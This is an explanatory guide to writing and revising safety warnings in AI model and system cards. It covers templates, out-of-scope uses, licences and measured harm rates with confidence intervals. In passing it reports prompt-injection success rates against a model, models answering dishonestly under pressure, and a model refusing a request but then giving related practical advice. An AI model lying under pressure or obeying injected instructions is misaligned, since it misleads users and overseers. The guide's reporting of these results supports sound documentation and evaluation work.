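# Safety Warnings in AI Model Cards: How They Are Written and Revised

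## What a model card is and where its warnings appear

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. Cards range from a few lines on a download page to more than 200 pages for some leading commercial models. Developers also use the card for warnings, meaning statements that the model may produce harmful, false or otherwise problematic output.

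Mitchell, Wu and colleagues at Google introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model they release. They circulated a draft in October 2018 and presented the final version at a conference in January 2019, so the template is often dated 2019.

### The problem

By 2018 organisations were using trained models in hiring, health care, education and policing. A trained model is easy to reuse, and the person who reuses it may know nothing about the data it was trained on. Any documentation contained little about how well the model worked, for whom, or for what purpose. Someone who put a model to a new use therefore had no way to learn its systematic faults until the people affected by them complained. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found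 that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's failure on one group. If a group makes up 5% of a test set, a model can get every member of it wrong and still score 95%. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" therefore mainly calls for results broken down by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender.

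### The nine sections of the template

Five of the template's nine sections mostly describe the model and its tests. Model Details covers who made the model and when, which version it is, how that version differs from earlier ones, the licence, and an address for questions. Metrics covers the performance measures and any cut-off score used to turn the model's output into a yes or a no. Evaluation Data and Training Data identify the data used to test and train the model. Quantitative Analyses gives the test results. These sections supply the evidence for a warning, but the warning itself fits more naturally in one of the other four: Intended Use, Factors, Ethical Considerations, or Caveats and Recommendations.

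The Intended Use section lists the tasks and users the developer had in mind, then the out-of-scope uses, for which the model is unsuitable. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A reader can check a plan against such an entry in a few seconds.

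The Factors section is a less obvious place for a warning. It covers whatever might make performance vary, such as groups of people, cameras and microphones, and lighting. The developer lists the factors that could matter and the factors they actually tested, and has to explain any difference. For instance, skin type matters for face detection, but a developer may have no test images with skin type labels. Saying so in the card warns readers that the developer hasn't tested how performance varies by skin type.

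In the Ethical Considerations section, the developer describes possible harms, who might suffer them, how likely they are and how bad they would be. A developer who cannot determine these details should record that the harms "were considered but remain unknown". The Caveats and Recommendations section covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data or the need for further tests.

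Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards. They also meant the card to follow a review that had found the model's foreseeable benefits greater than its risks, so its warnings were not meant to replace the decision whether to release the model.

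### The card for a toxicity classifier

One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for TOXICITY, a classifier that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, offered to websites through a service called Perspective API. The classifier scores each comment by how likely people are to perceive it as toxic.

The Intended Use section of the card lists support for human moderators and feedback to people writing comments. It excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. The card includes no reason for either exclusion. Conversation AI, the project behind the classifier, explained the first on its own web page, saying that "the models make too many errors." The paper's other example, a card for a smile detector, is better because it includes a reason. It excludes emotion detection and adds that annotators labelled smiles by physical appearance, not underlying emotion. A reader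 who knows the reason can work out which similar uses would also fail.

Mitchell and colleagues compared version 1 of the toxicity classifier with version 5, then the latest. They tested both on template sentences with different identity terms swapped in, so that each term appeared in both toxic and harmless sentences. For each term, they plotted pinned AUC. Plain AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC measures this for comments about one group against a background of comments about other groups.

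Version 1 of Perspective's toxicity classifier performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Jigsaw's early evaluations found the same problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The Perspective team then applied techniques to reduce the bias, and version 5 performed more evenly across the terms.

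On the card, though, only the charts differ between the two versions. The text lists the same intended uses for both and gives one caveat, that the synthetic test sentences cover only a small set of specific comments. Model Details has no version number and no account of what changed, although the template has a prompt for this. Someone who read only the text would not learn that version 1 had trouble with the word "gay". The explanation is in the body of the paper, which a website owner choosing a comment filter had little reason to open.

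Mitchell and colleagues concluded that a card needs an update with every new release of the model. Jigsaw published model cards and guidance on thresholds, which was more than most commercial services offered. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, it retrained its toxicity classifier silently, with no changelog and no way for users to stay on a fixed version. They cite a 2023 test by Pozzobon and colleagues, which rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text prompts, with a later version of the classifier. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

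People also used this classifier in settings where it had not been tested, a problem that model cards were supposed to reduce. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers that used it and found 29 that used it to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to grade language models. In another study they cite, the classifier's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress matched human judgments of incivility poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.33 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, and 1 is perfect). The original card offered the classifier for "a wide range of use cases", which excluded none of these uses. Jigsaw will keep the service running until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

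### Cards on Hugging Face

Cards for open models, whose files anyone can download, usually appear on the Hub, a site run by the company Hugging Face that holds millions of models. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the cards are meant to inform users of each model's limitations and biases. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends that developers write one but does not require it.

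A card on the Hub is a text file named README.md in the same repository as the model's files. The repository is under version control, so anyone can see earlier versions of the card and when each change was made. Since May 2022, any member of the site has been able to propose an edit, known as a pull request. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* (2022), which announced the feature, listed better disclosure of ethical biases in model cards as one use for it. The model's owner decides whether to accept an edit and can turn off pull requests, as Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions* explains.

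Hugging Face's current template, the *Annotated Model Card Template*, keeps much of the 2019 material and gives warnings more prominent headings. Its Uses section covers direct use, use as part of a larger product, and out-of-scope use. The next section, Bias, Risks, and Limitations, is what people usually mean by a card's limitations section. The template uses "bias" to mean a stereotype or a gap in performance between groups, "risk" to mean a social problem the model might cause, and "limitation" to mean a likely technical failure. Recommendations for dealing with each go directly underneath.

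Hugging Face also divides the writing by expertise. The developer who trained the model is best placed to describe its limitations, while someone who studies technology and society, such as a lawyer, ethicist or sociologist, is needed to describe its biases and risks. On a small project, one person may have to do all of the writing.

Many models on the Hub are adapted from other models, called base models. A fine-tuned model is a base model trained further on new data. People also compress models or merge several into one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes a field in the card's metadata for naming the base model, which the Hub then displays on the new model's page. The base model's warnings stay on its own card. Readers have to look for them there and judge whether they still apply, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

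### System cards

The leading laboratories publish longer documents called system cards, which cover both the model and its safeguards. Safeguards are measures inside or outside the model that prevent or limit harmful output, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A system prompt, which gives the model the deployer's standing instructions before any user message, is also a safeguard if it includes safety rules. People use the names "model card" and "system card" loosely. For example, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, uses both for the same document.

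That document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows why a card needs to describe the safeguards. (It is dated September 1. Anthropic launched the 5.2 versions on November 9, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).) Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers learned in training. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to vetted people and organisations. A warning that is true of Mythos may be false of Fable, so Anthropic marks which one it used in each test.

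The main warnings are in the executive summary, where Anthropic reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, that it was less honest under pressure, and that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests. The table of contents has no heading for intended or out-of-scope use, but a short section refers readers to Anthropic's Usage Policy for prohibited uses.

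A system prompt alone can make a large difference to a test result. In the system card summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% on a test of political even-handedness with no added instructions, and 95.7% on the company's own site, where a system prompt applies. A downstream developer, who builds a product on another company's model, starts from the lower score.

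Laboratories revise these cards in two ways. A changelog is a dated list, inside the card, of edits since publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and added a changelog by the next day. It recorded that Anthropic had removed a quotation that came from a different model, corrected its account of an outside group's findings, and made smaller fixes. An addendum is a separate document that supplements an earlier card after the model or the evidence has changed. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) did this for Claude Opus 4.1. In August 2026, OpenAI published a similar supplement for updated models, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which relies on the original GPT-5.6 card to describe the safeguards.

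### Warnings, licences, usage policies and product notices

The warnings in a model card are easy to confuse with instructions in several other texts about what to do or not do with a model.

| Text | Who reads it | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in a card | People choosing, studying or building on the model | No. The reader is free to ignore it |
| Licence | People who download, modify or redistribute the model | Yes, as a condition of permission to use it |
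| Usage policy | Customers and users of a company's hosted models | Yes, as part of the terms of service; the company can cut off access |
| Product notice | People using a finished product, who may never see the card | Usually not, since it only informs |

A website that let the toxicity classifier delete comments with no human involved would be going against the model card's advice, but it would be breaking a rule only if Jigsaw's terms of service also excluded that use. How far a court would enforce a particular licence or policy depends on the wording and the country.

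In practice these texts overlap. Some cards include terms of use, as Google's *Explore a model card* notes. Hugging Face's template has a line for the licence under Model Details, but its instructions have the writer link to the licence's conditions rather than include them in the Uses section. The Hub also has something close to a product notice. An owner can tag a model as not suitable for all audiences, and visitors must then click through a message to reach the card.

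Someone drafting a warning has to decide which of these texts to put it in. A sentence in the card can't forbid a use, so a prohibition has to go in the licence or the usage policy, perhaps with a safeguard to back it up. Users of a finished product have little reason to open the card, so if they are the people at risk, the downstream developer has to repeat the warning in the product.

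## Stating intended and out-of-scope uses

From a card's use section, a reader should be able to work out whether the developer's tests cover their plan. The developer can draft it from the test results, in this order:

1. Name the users and tasks that the tests support.
2. Name the uses that the tests don't support, and record for each whether the model did badly or nobody tested it.
3. Name the uses that the developer forbids whatever the tests show.

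A developer who lists the uses they hope for can include one that the test results count against. Mitchell and colleagues' example smile detector missed many smiles on men and often labelled older men as smiling when they weren't. In the body of their paper, they concluded that it would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than noticing the absence of one, as in an app that picks out fun moments. One entry on the card, that the detector is "particularly intended for younger audiences", fits the results for older men. Another entry, describing pictures to people who are blind, fits the results badly because the descriptions would often miss that a man is smiling. The card doesn't caution readers about this.

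The tests also limit how broadly a developer can describe a task. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes plants, either worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. If all the test photographs come from the Pacific Northwest, the card should state that the model is intended only for that region.

For out-of-scope uses, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" suggests considering what readers might confuse the model with, and recommending a better model where one exists. One of its sample entries limits a classifier to black-and-white images and directs readers to the same group's classifier for colour images.

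The third step depends on the developer's judgement about the use itself. Laws in some places require developers to disclose intended uses, but developers choose most of the prohibitions in their cards themselves.

### Unsuited, untested and prohibited

CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021, scores how well text matches an image, so a user can sort pictures into any categories they type. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists several kinds of exclusion under one heading, "Out-of-Scope Use Cases". It limits use to English because OpenAI had not purposely trained or evaluated CLIP in other languages. It advises against uses such as image search in a constrained setting unless someone first tests the model thoroughly for that purpose. It also excludes certain uses in surveillance and facial recognition "regardless of performance of the model".

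These exclusions differ in what would lift them.

| Statement | What the developer knows | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuited | The model does this badly, or its training makes failure likely | A better model |
| Untested | Nothing reliable either way | Good results from a test in the setting where people will use it |
| Prohibited | The use is unacceptable, however well the model does it | A change in the developer's policy |

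CLIP's model card gives OpenAI's reasons for ruling out certain uses, so a careful reader can tell which objections good test results would answer. If a company tests CLIP on German captions and gets good results, it has answered OpenAI's objection to that use. Good results on surveillance footage wouldn't answer the objection to surveillance, because OpenAI did not base that exclusion on accuracy. If a card only listed "German text, surveillance" as out of scope, readers would have to guess at this difference.

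Readers may guess wrong about why a model card lists a use as out of scope. If they mistake a prohibition for a gap in testing, they may think a good score removes it. If they mistake a known failure for a gap in testing, they may run a quick check, see no problem and go ahead. They may also drop a workable plan because they mistake a gap in testing for a known failure.

OpenAI's reason for the surveillance exclusion is muddled. The exclusion applies "always", but the stated reason is that such uses can be premature "currently", because testing norms and checks are lacking. Someone could fairly argue that the exclusion lapses once those norms exist. A developer that means a prohibition to be permanent should give a reason that will continue to apply.

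### Three ways to draw the boundary

The most straightforward method is to list the uses in the card itself. The card for *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, a 2022 image generator from the research group CompVis, has the same use section as CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The section has one entry under "Out-of-Scope Use", which is generating true depictions of people or events, because the model "was not trained to be factual". It has eight entries under "Misuse and Malicious Use", including "Impersonating individuals without their consent". The two headings separate unsuitable uses from prohibited ones, and a reader deciding whether to download the model can find both on the same page.

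But a list can only cover what its writers thought of, and CompVis took this one from the card for another image generator, DALL-E Mini. The intended uses are also unclear. The card offers the model "for research purposes only" but lists "Applications in educational or creative tools" as a possible research area. A company that sells a drawing app could read this as either including or excluding its product.

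OpenAI's CLIP card uses a second method, excluding nearly all uses. "Any deployed use case of the model" is out of scope, whether commercial or not. This is an honest boundary for a developer who has tested a model only for research, and it covers deployments the developer didn't foresee. But it gives little help to people who deploy the model anyway. Hugging Face shows 6,420,782 downloads of this version of CLIP in a month, a figure that doesn't separate research from products. CompVis used the same version in Stable Diffusion to process prompts. The Stable Diffusion card names the component but doesn't mention OpenAI's exclusion, and the licence CompVis adopted in August 2022 permits commercial use of the whole system.

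The third method is to refer readers to a separate policy. In the model summaries on Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the entry for acceptable uses is "See our Usage Policy" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. One policy can cover every model, the company can change it in one place, and customers have agreed to it. A separate policy is the best place for prohibitions when a company hosts its own models and can cut off a customer's access.

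A policy shared by all Claude models is a poor place to state unsuited and untested uses, because these differ from model to model. Further down the same page, Anthropic reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases but 24.4% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra protections it adds in its products. Someone choosing a model to browse untrusted websites needs to know these results but is unlikely to find them in the shared policy. Referring to a policy works well if the card also has a short list of unsuited and untested uses for that model.

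### Models with too many uses to list

Intended and out-of-scope uses are easier to state for a smile detector than for a model that will attempt almost anything a user types. Developers find the scope of such models hard to define. They can't test every use, and results from one use may not carry over to a similar one. When OpenAI had CLIP sort photographs of people into categories that included crimes and animals, it found significant disparities by race and gender. The disparities shifted when OpenAI changed the set of categories, which each user of CLIP chooses for themselves.

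A model card can describe conditions instead of tasks. Conditions such as "English only" or a requirement that a person review the output apply to any task, and readers can check them without knowing what the developer had in mind. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to the deployment setting. Its proposed template has fields for intended and discouraged uses, a later field for what the developer did not evaluate, and a checklist of deployment assumptions, such as that others will fine-tune the model or that nobody will monitor its use. Conditions work when failures depend on something visible, such as the language or length of a text. They work less well for a chatbot's false statements, which can appear in answers to ordinary questions.

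Another option is to exclude uses by their consequences, for instance any decision about someone's health, credit or employment. This covers tasks that nobody foresaw and puts the strictest limits where errors do the most harm, but it is hard to decide how broad the exclusion should be. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, bans using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". A later licence from BigCode, a research project on models that write code, bans medical advice only if the user intends it as a substitute for professional advice, which allows a health information site that sends people to a doctor. But either wording could miss a tool that gives no advice, such as the speech recogniser Whisper, which some hospitals use to transcribe consultations and whose errors can end up in a patient's record. The wording "Do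 not use where an error could affect someone's treatment without a clinician checking the output" would cover this use.

Credit and employment also need to be named explicitly. Both licences restrict fully automated decisions that harm a person's "legal rights", but a rejected job applicant may not have lost any legal right. The CompVis licence might still cover a biased hiring tool, because it bans uses that have the effect of discriminating. The BigCode licence bans only uses intended to discriminate, and intent is much harder to show.

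A developer can also require whoever deploys the model to test it. OpenAI did this for undeployed uses of CLIP, asking for "thorough in-domain testing" with a fixed set of categories. The deployer knows the users, the language and the consequences of a mistake, so it is the right party to run the test. But it may be a small company with a launch date and no testing staff, and nobody checks whether it ran the test. OpenAI set no pass mark and named no groups to compare, so a deployer can call almost any test thorough.

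These approaches work best together. Developers can set conditions on use to address known failures, and exclude uses where a mistake would do serious harm. Deployers can test the remaining uses, provided that the card describes a minimum test.

### How a licence passes restrictions on

A developer can also repeat a card's restrictions in the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed using licences to make limits on use legally enforceable. The best-known result is the OpenRAIL family of licences (RAIL stands for Responsible AI License). They allow free use and redistribution but restrict what people can do with the model, as the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains.

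Stable Diffusion's licence changed in August 2022. Patrick Esser, one of the model card's two writers, recorded the change in a code update, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. The earlier licence limited the model to research and forbade distributing content described in the card's misuse section, which gave that section legal force. The new one permits commercial use and lists its own banned uses, "informed by the model card". The lists differ in that the card counts gore as misuse but the licence doesn't ban it as such, while the licence bans medical advice, which the card never mentions. The update also added a recommendation against using the model in products without further safety measures, but a company could ignore this advice from CompVis and still comply with the licence.

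Under the new licence, anyone who shares the model or a version adapted from it, even as an online service, must include the same restrictions as an enforceable term in their own legal agreement. They must also give recipients a copy of the licence and require their own users to comply. The next developer to share the model has the same duties. BigCode's licence also protects the model card. People who share the model must keep its documentation and, if they have modified the model, document the changes to "the same or better quality".

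It is uncertain how much force this adds. Chae and colleagues point out that such licences rely mainly on copyright, which may not cover a model's weights, and that a developer can rarely see what people do with a downloaded model. BigCode's licence partly addresses the first problem by stating that it is also a contract. *BigScience OpenRAIL-M License*, an explanation on the OECD's website, argues that restrictions may deter misuse even before anyone enforces them. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the drafting, asks how far the licence was meant to express ethical concern and how far it was meant to act against unethical uses.

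Downstream developers mostly fail to pass the restrictions on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models to about 136,000 software projects whose code calls them. Where a model had a licence written for machine learning, such as OpenRAIL, only 0.4% of the projects' licences were of that kind. They judged that 35.5% of all the model-to-project links they could assess broke the model's licence, usually because the project had a permissive licence with no limits on use. That figure depends heavily on the rules for judging a conflict, and it fell to 3.2% with a European Commission tool that lacks rules for the newer machine-learning licences. Many of the projects may also just download the model from its original page, and it is debatable whether that triggers the duty to pass on its terms. Either way, people who use the finished software are unlikely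 to see the restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a similar shift away from restrictive licences as people adapt existing models into new ones on Hugging Face.

### Present practice on open models

Most popular open models have no use restrictions in their licences. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences, most often Apache 2.0. Only 21.2% had a card that referred to a usage policy. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their cards don't mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that a usage policy published beside an Apache licence is legally weak, because the licence already grants broad rights to use and share the model and leaves no room to restrict what the model is used for.

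Google's Gemma models show the change within one family. The *Gemma Terms of Use* make a list of prohibited uses part of the agreement, while *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for a 2026 model, gives the licence as Apache 2.0. NVIDIA also offers the model, and its own card describes Google's intended uses as a "broad intended-usage set", starting with content creation. Its section on usage and limitations opens with "These models have certain limitations that users should be aware of", which applies to any model.

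Gemma 4's licence doesn't restrict how the model is used, so the wording of its card matters more. The licence lets developers who fine-tune the model and share the result leave Google's account of its uses and limits out of the new card, which BigCode's terms would not allow.

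## Turning test results into a warning about harmful output

The sentence "This model may produce harmful content" is true of every language model. A reader can't use it to choose between two models or to decide whether a product needs a filter. A developer who has tested the model can write a more useful warning, one that covers:

1. What the model does, such as giving unsafe medical advice or insulting a group of people.
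2. The conditions in which it does this, including the language, the length of the conversation, and any system prompt or filter.
3. How often it does this, and out of how many tests.
4. Whom the output can harm, which may be the user or someone who never uses the model.
5. How the developer ran the test, including who or what judged the answers.
6. What the developer still doesn't know.
7. What the reader should do.

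The rate of harmful output is the part of a warning most likely to mislead on its own, because it depends on the test and the conditions. A percentage improvement is even less informative. In an addendum to its GPT-5 card, which covers conversations with people in distress, OpenAI reports that it reduced responses falling short of its standard by 65–80%. A reduction of that size could leave one bad response in ten or one in ten thousand, so readers also need the rate that remains. OpenAI does explain in the addendum that a language model checked each response against the company's policy on disallowed content.

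### Four grades of wording

Published warnings differ in how much the developer had to know about the model to write them. A general warning needs no evidence about the particular model. In its card for a small text model released in November 2024, the workplace software company ServiceNow warns that the model "may generate unintended or harmful content based on how it is prompted". It adds elsewhere in the card that "all LLMs" (large language models) can produce objectionable output.

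ServiceNow could have been more specific. One of the model's jobs is to detect offensive text. The card lists recall (the share of harmful items a detector catches) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags) among the measures ServiceNow used, but gives no results for either. With those two figures, a customer could estimate how much abuse would get past the detector and how many harmless messages it would flag. The card's instructions are more useful than its warnings. They tell customers to have a person review the output before using it, to test the model in their own application, and to report harmful text.

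A developer can also infer a warning from the training data. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* explains that the models learned from text that includes toxic content and "may generate toxic text" as a result. The card lists obscenities, sexually explicit content, and messages that stereotype groups of people, which a downstream developer can at least test for. But the same inference applies to any model trained on similar text, and it doesn't show how much later training reduced the problem.

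Cohere tested both models with BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts for measuring bias about profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. It concluded that both "show a lack of bias, with generations that are very rarely toxic." The text doesn't include a rate. "Very rarely" could mean one answer in 100 or one in 10,000, and a test this large is easily enough to distinguish between them. For instance, if 24 out of 24,000 answers were toxic, the rate would be 0.10%, with a margin of error of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

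"A lack of bias" is also too strong, because Cohere then reports remaining differences between the two models on gender and religion. It later warns that users may still see toxic text "especially over long conversations with multiple turns", but it reports no test of long conversations. A reader building a chatbot would want to know whether Cohere based that warning on something it saw or on a guess.

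An observed warning describes what testers saw the model do. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a good example, about answers meant to reduce the harm of drug use and similar behaviour. The model often declined the user's direct request but then gave closely related practical advice. In one test it declined to name a dose for an injection, then described in detail how to make an injection safer. A downstream developer can learn from this that a filter has to check the whole answer, because one that checks only for an opening refusal would let these answers through.

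A warning based on measurements adds a rate to the description of the behaviour, so readers know what goes wrong and roughly how often. For example, Anthropic found that 94.67% of Fable 5.1's responses to single harmful requests were harmless when the model had no system prompt, give or take 0.73 percentage points.

A score reported without explanation can be as hard to use as a vague warning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports an average political bias of 0.79, or 0.89 with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, on a scale where 0 means no bias, 0.5 some bias and 1 significant bias. Both scores are high on this scale, but the card doesn't discuss them, give the direction of the bias or recommend anything to developers. The surrounding text describes safeguards that improve the model's objectivity, so a reader who skipped the table would get the wrong impression.

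### Reporting a result that got worse

Developers have a reason to be vague when a new model does worse than the old one, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card reports such a result in some detail. Anthropic sent several Claude models harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted the responses that didn't help with the harm. It ran the test with no system prompt through its API, which developers use to build on the model. It then repeated the test with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer site. The table converts Anthropic's figures into the share of responses that failed.

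| Model | Failed, no system prompt | Failed, with the claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered on claude.ai |

Fable 5.1 did worst of the five without a system prompt, but adding one brought it practically level with the best. A company choosing between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it read the results with or without a system prompt. Failure rates show the size of the change more clearly than the scores of 96.34% for Opus 5 and 94.67% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time, nearly one and a half times Opus 5's rate of 3.66%.

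Anthropic says most of the gap between these two models came from requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. It adds that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the failed responses discouraged drug use. Readers need this information to judge how serious the failures behind the 5.33% were, but it doesn't explain why the result got worse, since Anthropic graded the older models in the same test.

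The executive summary gives only the general comparison with recent Claude models, without a figure or any mention of drugs. Three weeks later, Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 was better. It named illegal substances as the main reason for a slightly lower score. It also separated longer conversations by subject, reporting an improvement on biological weapons and worse results on surveillance and influence operations. Many people will read only the summary, so it should name the subject and give the figure.

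The advice to readers is also hard to find. Anthropic encourages developers who use its API to add safety instructions in a system prompt, but it does so in the section on child safety, several pages after the overall results, where a developer building a health service might not look. The advice matters for health as well. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases with no system prompt and 94% with the one from claude.ai. The margins of error were wide, at 14 and 7 points, but the gap is much larger than they could explain.

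A drafter could put all this into a short warning for the summary:

> With no system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.3% of single harmful requests, up from 3.7% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the increase involved illegal drugs. The model often refused the request but then gave related practical details. Our grading was strict, and many of these responses discouraged drug use. With the claude.ai system prompt, the rate was 0.5%. We recommend that developers building on the API add their own safety instructions and test them on the subjects their users will raise.

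### Figures measured with safeguards on

If a developer tests a model with its filters and system prompt in place, the result includes only the failures that those safeguards did not prevent.

Suppose a model answers 20% of harmful requests when it runs alone, and a filter blocks 95% of such requests whatever their subject. With the filter, the model answers 1%. Another model that answers 1% without a filter would get the same score, so readers couldn't tell from the score that the first model is 20 times as likely to answer a harmful request when neither has a filter.

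Real results can differ by even more. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 100% of the suicide and self-harm conversations with the claude.ai system prompt and 58% without a system prompt. A card that gave only the first figure would be accurate for the consumer site but would give developers who use the API no reason to suspect a problem.

xAI puts a fixed safety policy at the start of Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, ahead of any customer instructions, and trains the model to follow it. The main safety result in the model card is an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests, with reasoning on or off. xAI reports that including the policy "greatly reduces" the rate but gives no figure for the model without it, so readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 2% or from 60%.

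That may not matter much to xAI's own API customers, who can't remove the policy, but it would matter a great deal to anyone running the model without the policy. xAI rounds to two decimal places, so the reported 0.00 could be anything below 0.5%, and it doesn't give the number of prompts. It also uses filters that reject some classes of harmful request, but doesn't say whether they were on during this test.

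xAI does give figures with and without an instruction for honesty. It used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that put pressure on a model to lie. The model gave dishonest answers to 47% with reasoning on and 63% with it off. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. It then recommends that developers who need truthful answers turn reasoning on and include such an instruction. This is the best warning in the card, because a developer can see how much each step helps and how much dishonesty remains after both.

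Even here, readers may be unsure whether the deployed model includes the honesty instruction. According to one passage, xAI has implemented it in Grok 4 Fast, but according to a later passage, the deployed system prompt has no explicit instruction of this kind. A developer who believed the earlier passage might leave the instruction out, and would then get the 47% result while expecting 21%.

A model card should state which safeguards were on for each test result, and give a result for every setup that readers can use. For an open model, that always includes the bare model, with no system prompt or filters, because people who download it can delete the system prompt and don't receive the developer's filters unless the developer publishes those too. A developer that hosts its own model may reasonably lead with the result for the product. But a result for the bare model is still useful, because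 system prompts and filters can change overnight while the model stays the same.

### A worked example: 12 harmful answers in 400

The model, test and results in this example are invented. A small company is about to publish an open chat model and wants to know how safely it answers questions about medicines. Its staff write 400 questions in English, including 100 about doses for children. They ask the bare model each question in a new conversation. A pharmacist reads the answers and marks 12 as unsafe.

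The observed rate is 12 divided by 400, or 3.0%. A different set of 400 similar questions would probably have given a slightly different number, so the company also needs a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, n the number of tests and z is 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 400, this formula gives a range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the company repeated the test many times with new questions from the same source, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7%. It works badly when failures are rare, and when there are none it gives a range of zero to zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail.

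The company then checks which questions produced the 12 unsafe answers. Nine came from the 100 questions about children, a rate of 9% (interval about 5% to 16%). The other three came from the 300 questions about adults, a rate of 1% (interval about 0.3% to 2.9%). The overall figure of 3.0% therefore understates the rate for parents and overstates it for most other people. It also depends on the company's decision to make a quarter of the questions about children.

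The same finding looks very different at each of the four grades of wording:

| Grade | Wording |
|---|---|
| General | The model may give harmful medical information. |
| Inferred from training data | The model learned partly from web forums, so it may repeat unsafe advice about medicines. |
| Observed | When asked about a child, the model sometimes gives the adult dose. |
| Measured | The model gave an unsafe answer to 9 of 100 questions about doses for children. |

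The company could write this for its limitations section:

> The model sometimes gives unsafe doses of medicine, especially for children. In our test it gave unsafe answers to 12 of 400 questions (3.0%, 95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%), including 9 of the 100 about children. We asked the questions in English, one at a time, with no system prompt or filter, and a pharmacist judged the answers. We wrote the questions ourselves and have not tested other languages or longer conversations, so the rate in your product may be higher or lower. A pharmacist or doctor should check the model's answers about doses before patients or parents see them.

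A reader can also use the figures to plan. A pharmacy chain planning for 10,000 similar questions a month could expect about 300 unsafe answers, with an interval of about 170 to 520. If most of its questions come from parents, it should expect more.

### When the test finds nothing

Now suppose that the pharmacist had found no unsafe answers. The company might want to write that the model gives safe advice about medicines, but 400 questions aren't enough to support that. If the true rate were 0.75%, the chance of getting 400 safe answers in a row would be 0.9925 multiplied by itself 400 times, which is about 5%. So zero in 400 still allows a rate of up to about 0.75%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, about 0.95%, because it allows for error in both directions. Either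 will do if the card names the method.)

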